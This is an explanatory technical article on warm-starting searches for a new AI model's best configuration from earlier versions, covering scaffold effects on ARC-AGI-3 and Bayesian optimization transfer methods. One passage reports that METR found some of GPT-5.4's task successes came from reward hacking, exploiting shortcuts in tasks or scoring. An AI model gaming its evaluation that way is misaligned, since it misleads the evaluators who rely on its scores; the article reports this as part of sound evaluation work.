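# Warm-starting the search for a new AI model's capabilities from earlier versions

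## Searching for what a model can do, and repeating the search at each release

Warm-starting, in the testing of AI models, means beginning the search for a new model's best performance from results for its earlier versions. Evaluators, who work in developers' safety teams, government institutes and independent organisations, search for the most a model can do because decisions about release and safeguards depend on it. A single test rarely shows this, because the same model scores very differently depending on how they run it, so they try many ways and look for the one that works best. They have to start again with each new release unless something they learned about the old model still holds for the new one.

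### One model, many scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline.

To play such a game, a language model needs a program that shows it the board, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it sees at each turn. That program, with the instructions, tools and memory it supplies, is the scaffold, which many 2026 papers call a harness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold. A configuration is the specific combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, sampling settings and compute budget used to run the model.

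ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for twelve configurations of one model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The configurations combine six levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts) with two scaffolds. Under the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories (compaction).

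| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The model is the same in every row and column. OpenAI had published the likely cause in July 2026, about five weeks before Astra came out, after studying an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Retaining the reasoning and using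 compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra point the same way. An evaluator also can't simply set everything to its maximum, because under the Standard scaffold the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

Scaffolds also affect scores outside games. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, the Princeton leaderboard HAL has three scores for Claude Opus 4.5. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33.33% and 42.22% with two scaffolds, and its page *Claude Code* lists 77.78% with a third, at lower cost than either. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models under fixed conditions, using general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7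 on the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault (counting them as failures gives 14 points), and the weakest scaffold also had a different web tool, so the control loop may not explain the whole gap. On the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

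Elicitation means finding the configurations in which a model performs best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

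### Why the best score is a lower bound

Even a long search cannot rule out that some untried configuration would do better. METR (2024), an independent evaluation organisation, warned in its guidelines that it is hard to set a ceiling on what "clever prompting and tooling" could achieve.

The problem is easiest to see with the compute budget, because an evaluator can raise it step by step. AISI researchers did this on several agent benchmarks in *More compute, more capability*. On a suite of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon on the suite rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. If scores are still climbing when the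 budget runs out, the last score reflects the budget rather than the limit of what the model can do. Extra compute does not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, which covers healthcare, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

The bound holds only if the score is sound. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited shortcuts in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one, so the winning configuration needs a second run on fresh tasks.

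### The search as a formal problem

Write v for a version of the model and X_v for the set of configurations in which it can run. Each configuration x in X_v has a true average score f_v(x), which the evaluator does not know. A test of x costs c_v(x) and returns a noisy reading of f_v(x). The evaluator has a total budget C and wants

M_v = the maximum of f_v(x) over all x in X_v.

After n tests, the evaluator recommends a configuration x̂. Its true score f_v(x̂) cannot exceed M_v, so it is a lower bound on M_v. Statisticians call the shortfall M_v − f_v(x̂) simple regret. An evaluator cannot compute it during a search because M_v is unknown. Researchers can compute it only in studies where someone has already tested every configuration.

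Bayesian optimization is a standard method for maximising a function that has no known formula and takes a lot of time or resources to test. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's two parts. A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule is a formula that uses those predictions to choose what to test next.

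The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of all configurations as jointly normal random quantities, and a covariance function k(x, x′) expresses how much the score of one configuration reveals about the score of another. With m for the average the evaluator expects before any test, the predicted mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

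Here y is the list of scores so far, K holds the covariances among the tested configurations, k(x) holds the covariances between x and each of them, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The prediction moves from m towards the scores of similar configurations, and the uncertainty shrinks near those already tested.

A common acquisition rule is the upper confidence bound,

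UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x),

and the evaluator tests whichever configuration has the highest value. A configuration can rank high because the surrogate predicts a good score or because nobody knows much about it, and the constant κ sets the balance between the two. The new result then goes into y, the predictions change, and the loop repeats until the budget is gone.

Astra has few enough configurations, twelve, to work through an example by hand. Suppose the evaluator expects 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 points, takes κ = 2 and ignores noise. Suppose also that scores have a correlation of 0.88 at neighbouring effort levels, 0.61 at two steps and 0.32 at three, and that changing the scaffold halves any correlation. Before the first test every configuration has the same bound, 50 + 2 × 20 = 90, so the evaluator picks one at random, in this case Standard at medium effort. It scores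 38.6%. After this one result the formulas reduce to μ = 50 − 11.4ρ and σ = 20√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation with the tested configuration.

| Untried configuration | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, high | 39.9 | 9.4 | 58.8 |
| Provider Adapter, medium | 44.3 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
| Standard, max | 46.3 | 18.9 | 84.1 |
| Provider Adapter, max | 48.1 | 19.7 | 87.6 |

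The rule picks Provider Adapter at max effort, the configuration least like the disappointing one, and it scores 98.6%. After that update, xhigh effort on the same scaffold has a predicted mean of 89.7 and the highest bound, 107.4, so the third test uses that configuration. (The bound can exceed 100% because a normal distribution has no upper limit.)

The search looks effective in this example largely because the correlations were given. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from test scores, and at the start there are none. Until a fair number of tests have been run, there is too little data for the surrogate model to estimate whether reasoning effort matters more than the scaffold, or whether prompts with similar wording produce similar results. The method therefore normally starts with a batch of more or less arbitrary tests. A search without earlier results is called a cold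 start, and it has almost no information to guide its first tests.

The problem gets worse as the search space grows. Ten prompts, five sets of tools, six effort levels and four budgets already give 1,200 configurations, and every further choice multiplies the number. Wang and colleagues call the extension to many dimensions a critical open challenge, because the space grows much faster than the number of tests anyone can run, and the estimated uncertainties of different candidates can become too similar to help choose among them.

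Evaluators can at least avoid testing poor candidates in full. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents GittinsEval, a method that tests configurations a few questions at a time. It gives each configuration an index that rises with its predicted score and with the value of learning more about it, and falls with its cost. The next batch of questions goes to the configuration with the highest index. In the general version, every configuration starts from the same prior (the assumption made before any testing), with a mean score of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. If a configuration then answers six of its first eight questions correctly, its estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.64 and its standard deviation drops from 0.20 to 0.13. On stored results from question-answering benchmarks, the method often came close to the best configuration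 at 1–2% of the cost of testing everything.

Those were short questions, and an agent task that takes hours allows fewer quick checks. A side experiment is more informative about warm-starting. Xie and colleagues replaced the general prior with one of four, chosen to match the benchmark's difficulty. Even this coarse hint generally brought the search closer to the best configuration, most clearly on hard subjects. However, they took the hint from the same data they then searched, so the gain is optimistic. In practice, an evaluator would have to get the hint from another source, most obviously the previous model's results.

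### What a new release changes

The source version s is the earlier model whose results the evaluator wants to reuse, and the target version t is the new model. A warm start is a search on t that begins with results from s. How useful those results are depends on two things that a release can change.

One is the score of a configuration that existed before, when f_t(x) differs from f_s(x). Under ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The ranking of configurations also changes, whereas an equal rise in every score would leave the old winner in place. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes how an inherited setting can become harmful. A prompt line such as "answer directly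 without deliberating" usually keeps Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking at length, but it does not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort and above. Thinking counts towards the output limit, so a request with a tight limit that used to produce an answer can now reach the limit before the answer begins. Anthropic tells users to repeat their sweep over effort levels and review the prompts they carry over. AISI says that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

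The other is the set of configurations, since X_t differs from X_s. On most platforms, Fable 5.2 rejects the older tool for operating a computer and requires a new set of tools. Results with the old tool then describe a configuration that nobody can run on those platforms, and the source version may have no results with the new tools. Longer runs are a less clear-cut case. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator could always have given an older model that many tokens, but if the model got stuck early, there was little reason to test such a long run until a later version could get further.

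Old scores can inform a search only where the two sets overlap. In the new part of X_t, a warm-started search has to extrapolate or begin cold.

New models come out in quick succession. ARC Prize's *Results* has entries for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. An evaluator who needed two months to search each model thoroughly would still have been working on most of them when the next one appeared.

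Whether a warm start is worthwhile depends on the tests saved and the capability missed. Tests saved is how many fewer tests, or how much less money, a warm start needs than a cold start to reach the same score. Capability missed is M_t − f_t(x̂), the difference between the target version's true best score and its score with the configuration the search selects. Its simplest form is the transfer gap, the shortfall when an evaluator tries only the source version's best configuration on the new model. The saving is recorded in the accounts, but measuring the missed capability requires paying for the wider search, as ARC Prize did for Astra. An evaluator who had kept the Standard scaffold from GPT-5.6 Sol and varied only the reasoning effort would have needed six tests of Astra instead of twelve, saved about $118,000, and missed 37.2 percentage points.

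## Statistical models that learn from several versions at once

The worked search on Astra relied on invented correlations between configurations. With results from source versions, an evaluator can estimate the correlations from data and also predict which configurations will do well before running the target version. Researchers have developed three kinds of model for this. A joint Gaussian process covers all versions at once. An ensemble keeps a separate Gaussian process for each version and averages their predictions. A pre-trained Gaussian process uses many earlier models to set the prior for an otherwise ordinary search.

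Most of the evidence comes from simulations, artificial test functions, and tuning hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Prompts and scaffolds are harder to model in at least one way, because most of the choices are categories rather than numbers.

### One Gaussian process for all versions

In an ordinary Gaussian process, the covariance function k(x, x′) relates only configurations to one another. A joint or "multi-task" Gaussian process also has to express how much one version reveals about another. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, describe the textbook form, which multiplies the two:

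Cov(f_v(x), f_w(x′)) = B(v, w) · k(x, x′)

B(v, w) measures the similarity of versions v and w, and k(x, x′) measures the similarity of configurations x and x′. The input is a list of test results, each with its version, configuration and score. Fitting searches for the entries of B and the parameters of k that make those scores most likely. The output is a predicted score and a standard deviation for every configuration on the target version, including untested ones. The acquisition rule can therefore use evidence from earlier versions from the first test onwards.

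A single old result is enough to see how the transfer works. Put each version's scores on a standard scale by subtracting that version's average over configurations and dividing by its standard deviation. Every score then has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and B(s, t) is simply the correlation ρ between the source and target versions. Suppose the evaluator has a noise-free score y for configuration x on the source version and wants to predict the score of the same configuration on the target version. In the Gaussian process formulas, m and τ² are 0, K is the single number 1 (the variance of the old score), and k(x) is the single number ρ. This gives

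μ = 0 + ρ · 1⁻¹ · (y − 0) = ρy

σ² = 1 − ρ · 1⁻¹ · ρ = 1 − ρ²

One can reach the same result by writing the new score as ρy plus an independent remainder. The first part has variance ρ², the total has to be 1, and so the remainder has variance 1 − ρ². For a configuration that scored two standard deviations above average on the old model, the predictions are:

| Correlation ρ | Predicted new score | Standard deviation |
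|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation by only 13%. Halving the standard deviation requires a correlation of about 0.87.

Without tests of the new model, the variance of the prediction of f_t(x) cannot fall below 1 − ρ², however many old results there are. Once the evaluator knows f_s(x) exactly, old scores for other configurations add nothing to the prediction, because the product form links them to f_t(x) only through f_s(x). Old results that do not include x itself are less informative. An old score for a similar configuration x′ enters the formulas with ρ · k(x, x′) in place of ρ, so a version correlation of 0.8 and a configuration correlation of 0.8 give an effective correlation of 0.64.

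The predictions are also on the standard scale. A prediction of 1.6 ± 0.6 means 74% ± 9 if the new model's scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 86% ± 6 if they average 70% with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator can choose the first test without knowing the new model's average and standard deviation, because they don't affect the order of the configurations, but needs them to put the first new score on the same scale as the old ones.

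*Warm Starting Bayesian Optimization* (Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, 2016) uses a sum where the textbook form has a product. It models each old score function as the current one plus a difference, f_s(x) = f_t(x) + δ_s(x), and assumes that the differences are independent of f_t and of one another. If f_t has variance 1 and the difference has variance d, the correlation between the versions is ρ = 1/√(1 + d), and on the standard scale the prediction is again ρy with variance 1 − ρ². The sum is more flexible because the difference can have its own covariance function, which can represent, for example, a release that raises scores by about the same amount for every prompt but by very different amounts for different scaffolds.

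Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Use the old results to set the parameters of the covariance functions, and compute a prediction for every configuration on the current problem.
2. Choose the configuration whose result would, on average, do most to raise the highest predicted mean (an acquisition rule known as the knowledge gradient). Test it, update the predictions, and repeat until the budget runs out.
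3. Recommend the configuration with the highest predicted mean.

The algorithm never needs to rerun an old problem, so it suits an evaluator who has a retired model's scores but no longer has access to the model.

The main test was a simulated factory that has to choose stock levels for eight items. Poloczek and colleagues made a sequence of related problems by changing demand, delivery times, costs and profits, mostly by a few per cent. With data from two earlier searches, the warm start was about 5% short of the best possible profit after ten tests. A cold start with the same acquisition rule was typically about 25% short after ten tests and still about 4% short after fifty. The warm start therefore needed roughly forty fewer tests to do about as well, even though the cold start's covariance parameters had been tuned to each problem beforehand. But these changes of a few per cent are much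 smaller than the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### A separate model for each source version

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so a joint model becomes slow when there are many source versions. Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, had 49 earlier searches of 50 tests each, or 2,450 results, which is too many for a single Gaussian process in this kind of search. They fitted one Gaussian process to each source separately and left it unchanged from then on. Another one, fitted only to the target's results, is updated after every test. The ensemble's prediction is a weighted combination of all of them:

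μ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

σ²(x) = Σ wᵢ² σᵢ²(x)

The weights depend on how well each model ranks the configurations tested on the target so far. Four configurations, for example, form six pairs. For each source, the method draws a plausible set of scores for the four from that source's Gaussian process and counts the pairs that come out in the wrong order. The target's own model has been fitted to the four scores, so to make the comparison fair, the method predicts each configuration with that configuration's result left out. It repeats the whole process many times, and each model's weight is the share of draws in which it put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. If the previous version's model did best in 620 of 1,000 draws, its weight is 0.62. Any tie that includes the target's model is counted in that model's favor.

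Ranking suits new releases well, because an equal rise in every score leaves the order unchanged.

However, a large number of poor sources can together take most of the weight from the useful ones, because some can get the order right by chance. With five target results, a source that orders configurations at random has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order completely right. Among 200 such sources, the chance that at least one does so in a given draw is more than 80%. Feurer and colleagues therefore drop a source when its median number of mistakes exceeds the 95th percentile of the target model's number of mistakes. Using the 80th or 99th percentile instead gave similar results.

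They tested the ensemble on support vector machines, a type of classifier, tuning six settings (three of them yes-or-no choices) on each of 50 datasets and using the other 49 as sources. From the fifth test onwards, it ranked best on average among the five methods compared. Together, the guard and the weights left more than half the sources with no weight at the start, and only about ten models had any by the twentieth test. On eight image classifiers at Facebook, with nine earlier searches as sources, the ensemble did better after nine tests than a cold start did after twenty. By then the target's own model carried about half the weight. Old sources accumulate ranking mistakes as target results come in, so their influence fades and a misleading source does most of its harm early.

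The weights are also least reliable early on. Three configurations have only six possible orders, so a useless source gets the order right by chance one time in six. The variance formula also suits model releases poorly because it treats the errors of the separate models as independent. Combining two models with equal weights and equal standard deviations gives a standard deviation only 0.71 times as large as either model's own. If both come from successive versions of the same AI model, they may well be wrong about the new version in the same direction, which would make the ensemble too confident.

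A Gaussian process needs a number for how similar two configurations are, but scaffold settings can be categories, with no obvious distance between two scaffolds or between having web access and not having it. The Astra example handled this crudely by halving the correlation whenever the scaffold changed. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (Trinkle, Ha and Chan, 2026) compared ensemble methods on nine benchmarks, in a framework where settings can be categories, whole numbers or continuous values. No weighting method was best on every benchmark. Methods that kept all weights positive mostly did better than methods that let a source count against the configurations it favoured. Choosing the first tests from old results also helped. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one method that did so beat every method with a random start.

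Trinkle and colleagues also tried an automatic switch that returns to an ordinary search when the source results seem to be causing negative transfer, which is when a warm start does worse than a cold start. The switch's effect varied across benchmarks, so an evaluator can't yet rely on the software to detect a bad source.

### Learning the prior from many earlier models

In most cold starts, the mean and covariance functions are generic guesses. *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperBO, a method that learns both from earlier problems. Wang, Dahl and colleagues assume that the score functions of all the sources and the target are independent draws from one unknown Gaussian process, so each earlier model's score function is an example of what a score function tends to look like.

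In the simplest case, evaluators have tested every earlier model on the same configurations. The results form a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each model. The average of a row estimates how well that configuration usually does, and the covariance between two rows estimates how far their scores rise and fall together from one model to the next. The Astra example used invented values for these quantities. Training adjusts the Gaussian process until its means and covariances match those in the table as closely as possible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch, and is zero only when two probability distributions are identical.

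If different models were run in different configurations, there is no such table, and training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the old results:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(Dᵢ | m, k, τ²)

N is the number of sources, Dᵢ holds the results for source i, and m, k and τ² are the mean function, covariance function and noise variance to be learned. For a source with n results yᵢ,

log p(Dᵢ) = −½ [(yᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − mᵢ) + log|Σᵢ| + n log 2π]

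where mᵢ holds the predicted means and Σᵢ the predicted covariances, noise included. The first term penalises predictions that are far from the scores, relative to the stated uncertainty. The second penalises stating more uncertainty than necessary. The output of training is a prior, and the search on the target then runs like a cold start, except that it begins with informed expectations. No separate correlation between particular versions appears anywhere, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of sources.

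To test HyperBO, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of about 50,000 training runs, which took roughly 12,000 machine-days. It covered 24 combinations of neural network, training data and batch size, with four settings to tune. On most of the test problems, HyperBO needed on average at most a third as many tests as the best competing method to reach that method's best result, even with every source that used the same training data as the target removed. On HPO-B, a public collection with 16 search spaces for older kinds of machine learning model, HyperBO was at least ten times faster than the best alternative.

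Those savings required a lot of source data. With only four results per source, every method that learned from earlier problems did worse than a cold start with a carefully hand-tuned prior. The version that matches the table needed about 100 results per source to be clearly ahead, and the likelihood version needed about 200. In a separate experiment, both were ahead with 18 or more sources. An evaluator with the same needs would need at least 100 configurations of each of 18 earlier models, whereas ARC Prize reported twelve configurations of Astra.

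With few sources, the learned prior also becomes overconfident as the search goes on. Wang and colleagues proved this for a finite set of configurations that were all tested on every source. With N sources, the expected predictive variance at the t-th test of the search is (N − t)/N times its correct value. With ten sources, it is half the correct value by the fifth test. The evaluator can correct for this on average by multiplying the variance by N/(N − t). The problem may be milder if each source has hundreds of results and the covariance depends only on the distance between configurations. In one example, three sources with 200 results each were enough for a useful prior.

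The assumption of independent draws is harder to fix. It treats a new release as one more random member of the group, but releases come in order and later ones can usually do more. A configuration that performed poorly with ten models in a row will get a low prior mean for the eleventh, even if the eleventh is the first model able to use it.

HPO-B also showed some apparent negative transfer. In most of its search spaces, methods that fitted the source data better also found better configurations. In spaces 5636 and 5859 the relation was reversed, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.32 between the training loss and the final regret. In space 5636, the method that best fitted the source data ended with more than three times the regret of the main HyperBO variant. Wang and colleagues noticed that 2 of the 54 source functions in space 5636 and 4 of the 56 in space 5859 were flat, meaning that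 every configuration had the same score, while none of the test functions were. They suggest that the flat functions caused the negative transfer.

This is plausible given the training objective. A flat function can be predicted with almost no variance, and the log|Σᵢ| term rewards that, so a few flat sources can pull the prior towards predicting that the choice of configuration hardly matters. But the evidence is only a co-occurrence in two search spaces, and another space, 5889, had a correlation of −0.33 with no flat functions reported. Removing the flat functions and training again would test the explanation directly. This matters to evaluators because a floor effect produces the same pattern. If an old model scored zero on a difficult agent task whatever the prompt or scaffold, its score function is flat because the model was weak, not because the configurations are equally good.

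### Estimating the correlation from a few tests

The savings reported so far depend on estimating how similar the versions are, often from very few scores. Hvarfner and colleagues at Meta tested whether a joint Gaussian process can do this in about the easiest case possible, where the old score function was just the new one rescaled, with a constant added. The true correlation was therefore 1, and old results should have been almost as good as new ones.

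In their illustration, the textbook model estimated a correlation of 0.88 from four old results and five new ones. By the formula above, that leaves a standard deviation of 0.47 when it should be zero. In a wider comparison, the textbook model did worse than a cold start on most of the five artificial functions tested.

They blame two things, one of which is standardization. ρy was derived as if each version's average and standard deviation were known, but in practice the evaluator estimates them from the same few results. With N independent results, the average is typically off by 1/√N standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by a fraction 1/√(2N) of its true value. For twelve results, these errors are about 0.29 standard deviations and 20%. The errors are likely to be larger for results left over from an earlier search, because a search concentrates on good configurations,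 which inflates the average.

Hvarfner and colleagues also state a theorem in which the scale error passes into the estimated correlation at the same rate. Their proof does not establish this, because multiplying one variable by a constant leaves a correlation unchanged, and the scale error cancels exactly in their derivation. The textbook model still underestimates the correlation in the experiments, and errors in the average may partly explain this.

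The other cause is a limit on what any estimate can achieve. Suppose someone has tested N configurations on both versions, there is no noise, and everything except ρ is known. An unbiased estimate of ρ then has a variance of at least

(1 − ρ²)² / (N(1 + ρ²))

With eight shared configurations and a true correlation of 0.3, the standard error is at least 0.31, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a weakly useful source from a useless one. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about 34 shared configurations. High correlations are easier to measure. At 0.8, the minimum standard error with eight configurations is 0.10. These are best cases, because the effective number of pairs is lower than N when the configurations tested on the two versions do not overlap, or are so similar that their scores are nearly redundant. Comparing ranks instead of scores increases the variance by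 about 10%, so ensembles that weight sources by ranking face the same limit.

A wrong correlation can change which configurations get tested. If the true correlation is 0.5, a configuration that scored one standard deviation below average on the old model should have an upper confidence bound (with κ = 2) of −0.5 + 2 × 0.87 = 1.23. An evaluator who believes the correlation is 0.9 gets −0.9 + 2 × 0.44 = −0.03 instead. Under the same belief, a configuration that scored average on the old model has a bound of 0.87, so the search will put the below-average configuration far down the list and may never test it.

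Hvarfner and colleagues recommend three changes, all of them simple:

- Fit each version's average and scale together with the rest of the model, so that uncertainty about them counts in the fit, instead of fixing them in advance.
- Rule out negative correlations. In one simulated run with two sources, both with a true correlation of 0.8, the model estimated 1.00 for one and −0.95 for the other.
- Run some of the old configurations again on the new version, so that there are direct pairs to compare.

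The second change makes sense for successive versions of a model, since it would be strange if everything that used to help now did harm. But when a source was uninformative, the restricted model's estimates clustered near 0 and near 1, so in some runs it relied almost completely on a useless source. The textbook form also has only one correlation for the whole search space, so it can't represent a release in which old prompts still work but old tool settings have become harmful.

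For the third change, they ran an experiment with eight old results per source, eight new results and a true correlation of 0.8. They varied how many of the new tests repeated an old configuration, and ran each condition ten times.

| New tests repeating an old configuration | Ackley function: mean estimate | Ackley function: runs with a wrong sign | Hartmann function: mean estimate | Hartmann function: runs with a wrong sign |
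|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.11 | 70% | 0.15 | 70% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.47 | 40% | 0.43 | 40% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.62 | 10% | 0.49 | 30% |

Repeating configurations clearly improves the estimate, although the estimate is still too low even with full overlap. Repeating them did not consistently lead to better configurations, because each test of an old configuration leaves one fewer test for new ones.

Even with the first two changes, the improved models only matched the cold start on the easier artificial functions. They remained behind on the harder ones, Ackley and Levy, even though the old results came from a scaled copy of the function being searched. Most of the ranking-based methods and other variants had similar trouble. Facebook may have seen large gains because it had more data, with nine sources of 30 results each, whereas the artificial sources had twelve results each. The improved models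 did beat the cold start when tuning neural networks on seven datasets, but there too the sources were rescaled copies of the target.

The closest case to a new release used three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The settings were the proportions of 19 kinds of training data, and the score measured how well the trained model followed instructions. Results for the two smaller models served as the source for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. The correlation with the largest model was 0.94 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.48 for the half-billion-parameter one. By the formula, an exact score from the middle model cuts the standard deviation by about two-thirds, while one from the smallest cuts it by only 12%. The improved joint models were among the stronger methods across this problem and two others, but none was best on all three. The test also favoured the joint models,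 because the scores to be searched came from a joint Gaussian process fitted to real results, so the models already had the right form.

### A proof that transfer can speed up the search

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion in *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer*. Their algorithm, DeltaBO, writes the target's score function as the source's plus a difference, f_t(x) = f_s(x) + δ(x). It fits a Gaussian process to the N old results once. After each test of the target, it subtracts the predicted old score from the new one and treats the remainder as a noisy measurement of δ(x). It assumes more noise where the predicted old score is uncertain. It next tests the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound for f_s(x) + δ(x).

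Their theorem concerns cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best score over all T tests of the target. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

cold start: √(T · γ_f)

DeltaBO: √(T · (T/N + γ_δ))

The information gain γ is the most that T tests can reveal about a function. It is large for functions that vary irregularly and small for functions that are smooth or vary little. When old results are plentiful, T/N is close to zero, and a difference with a quarter of the target's information gain halves the bound. Dividing the bound by T gives a limit on the expected simple regret of a configuration picked at random from those tested, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

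The proof assumes that the source function and the difference are independent draws from two Gaussian processes, and the user has to supply the covariance function of each. For a real gain, the difference must also be easier to learn than the target, and old tests must greatly outnumber new ones. Lin and colleagues say that when the difference is as hard to learn as the target, the bound is no better than for a cold start, and in practice a search that relies on a badly matched source may do worse.

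In experiments, DeltaBO also had lower cumulative regret than six other methods. One task was to tune two classifiers on breast cancer data, with 90 old results and 30 new tests. The old and new problems shared three-quarters of their data, so it was reasonable to assume that the difference between them was smooth.

The theorem is consistent with the work at Meta. It shows how much a search gains when someone has already described the relation between the versions correctly, while Hvarfner and colleagues show how wrong a model's estimate of that relation can be when it is based on a dozen scores. Their easy case, in which every score rises by half, falls outside the theorem because the difference between the versions is 0.5 · f_s(x), which depends entirely on the source function. Benchmark scores with a ceiling have the same problem, since a configuration that already scores 95% can gain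 at most five points and one that scores 20% can gain up to eighty.

On the day of a release, an evaluator has no results for the target version, so the correlation with its predecessor has to be estimated from other data, most obviously earlier pairs of versions. For instance, how well GPT-5.6's scores predicted GPT-6's gives a first guess at how well GPT-6's will predict its successor's. Poloczek and colleagues similarly carry covariance parameters over from earlier problems and re-estimate them only periodically. If a release changes more than the previous ones did, a correlation estimated this way will be too high, and the search will give old results too much weight.

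## Carrying over starting points, search ranges and beliefs about the best setting

Most evaluators have too few shared results to estimate how closely two versions resemble each other. Several simpler methods skip this estimate and fit the surrogate model only to the target version's results, as in a cold start. They use old results only to choose the first tests, narrow the search ranges, or set a prior over the optimum, which gives each configuration a probability of being the best one.

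### Choosing the first tests

The smallest possible transfer is to test the source version's best configuration on the target version and then search from scratch. If that configuration does badly, the evaluator has wasted only one test.

With several source versions there are several old winners to choose from. Bai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, describe a method by Wistuba and Grabocka that chooses the starting configurations as a set. For each source version k, it puts a configuration's shortfall on a scale from 0 (the version's best score) to 1 (its worst):

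d_k(x) = (max f_k − f_k(x)) / (max f_k − min f_k)

It then looks for the set S with the smallest total Σ_k min d_k(x), where the minimum runs over the configurations in S. Each source version therefore counts only the member of S that suits it best. Here is an invented example with three configurations, of which the evaluator can afford to test two:

| Configuration | Shortfall, version 1 | Shortfall, version 2 | Shortfall, version 3 | Average |
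|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A and B have the best averages, but together they leave a total shortfall of 0.50, all of it on version 3. A and C leave only 0.05. If version 3 is the latest model, C may be a configuration that earlier models were too weak to use, and an evaluator who chose by average would leave it out.

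In *Large Scale Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Maus and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose the starting points. Their method, BOLT, fine-tunes GPT-4o mini on past searches. Each training example pairs the description of a past problem with one of the best solutions that Bayesian optimization found for it. Given the description of a new problem, the model writes candidate solutions. Bayesian optimization tests and improves them, and the best results join the training data for the next round.

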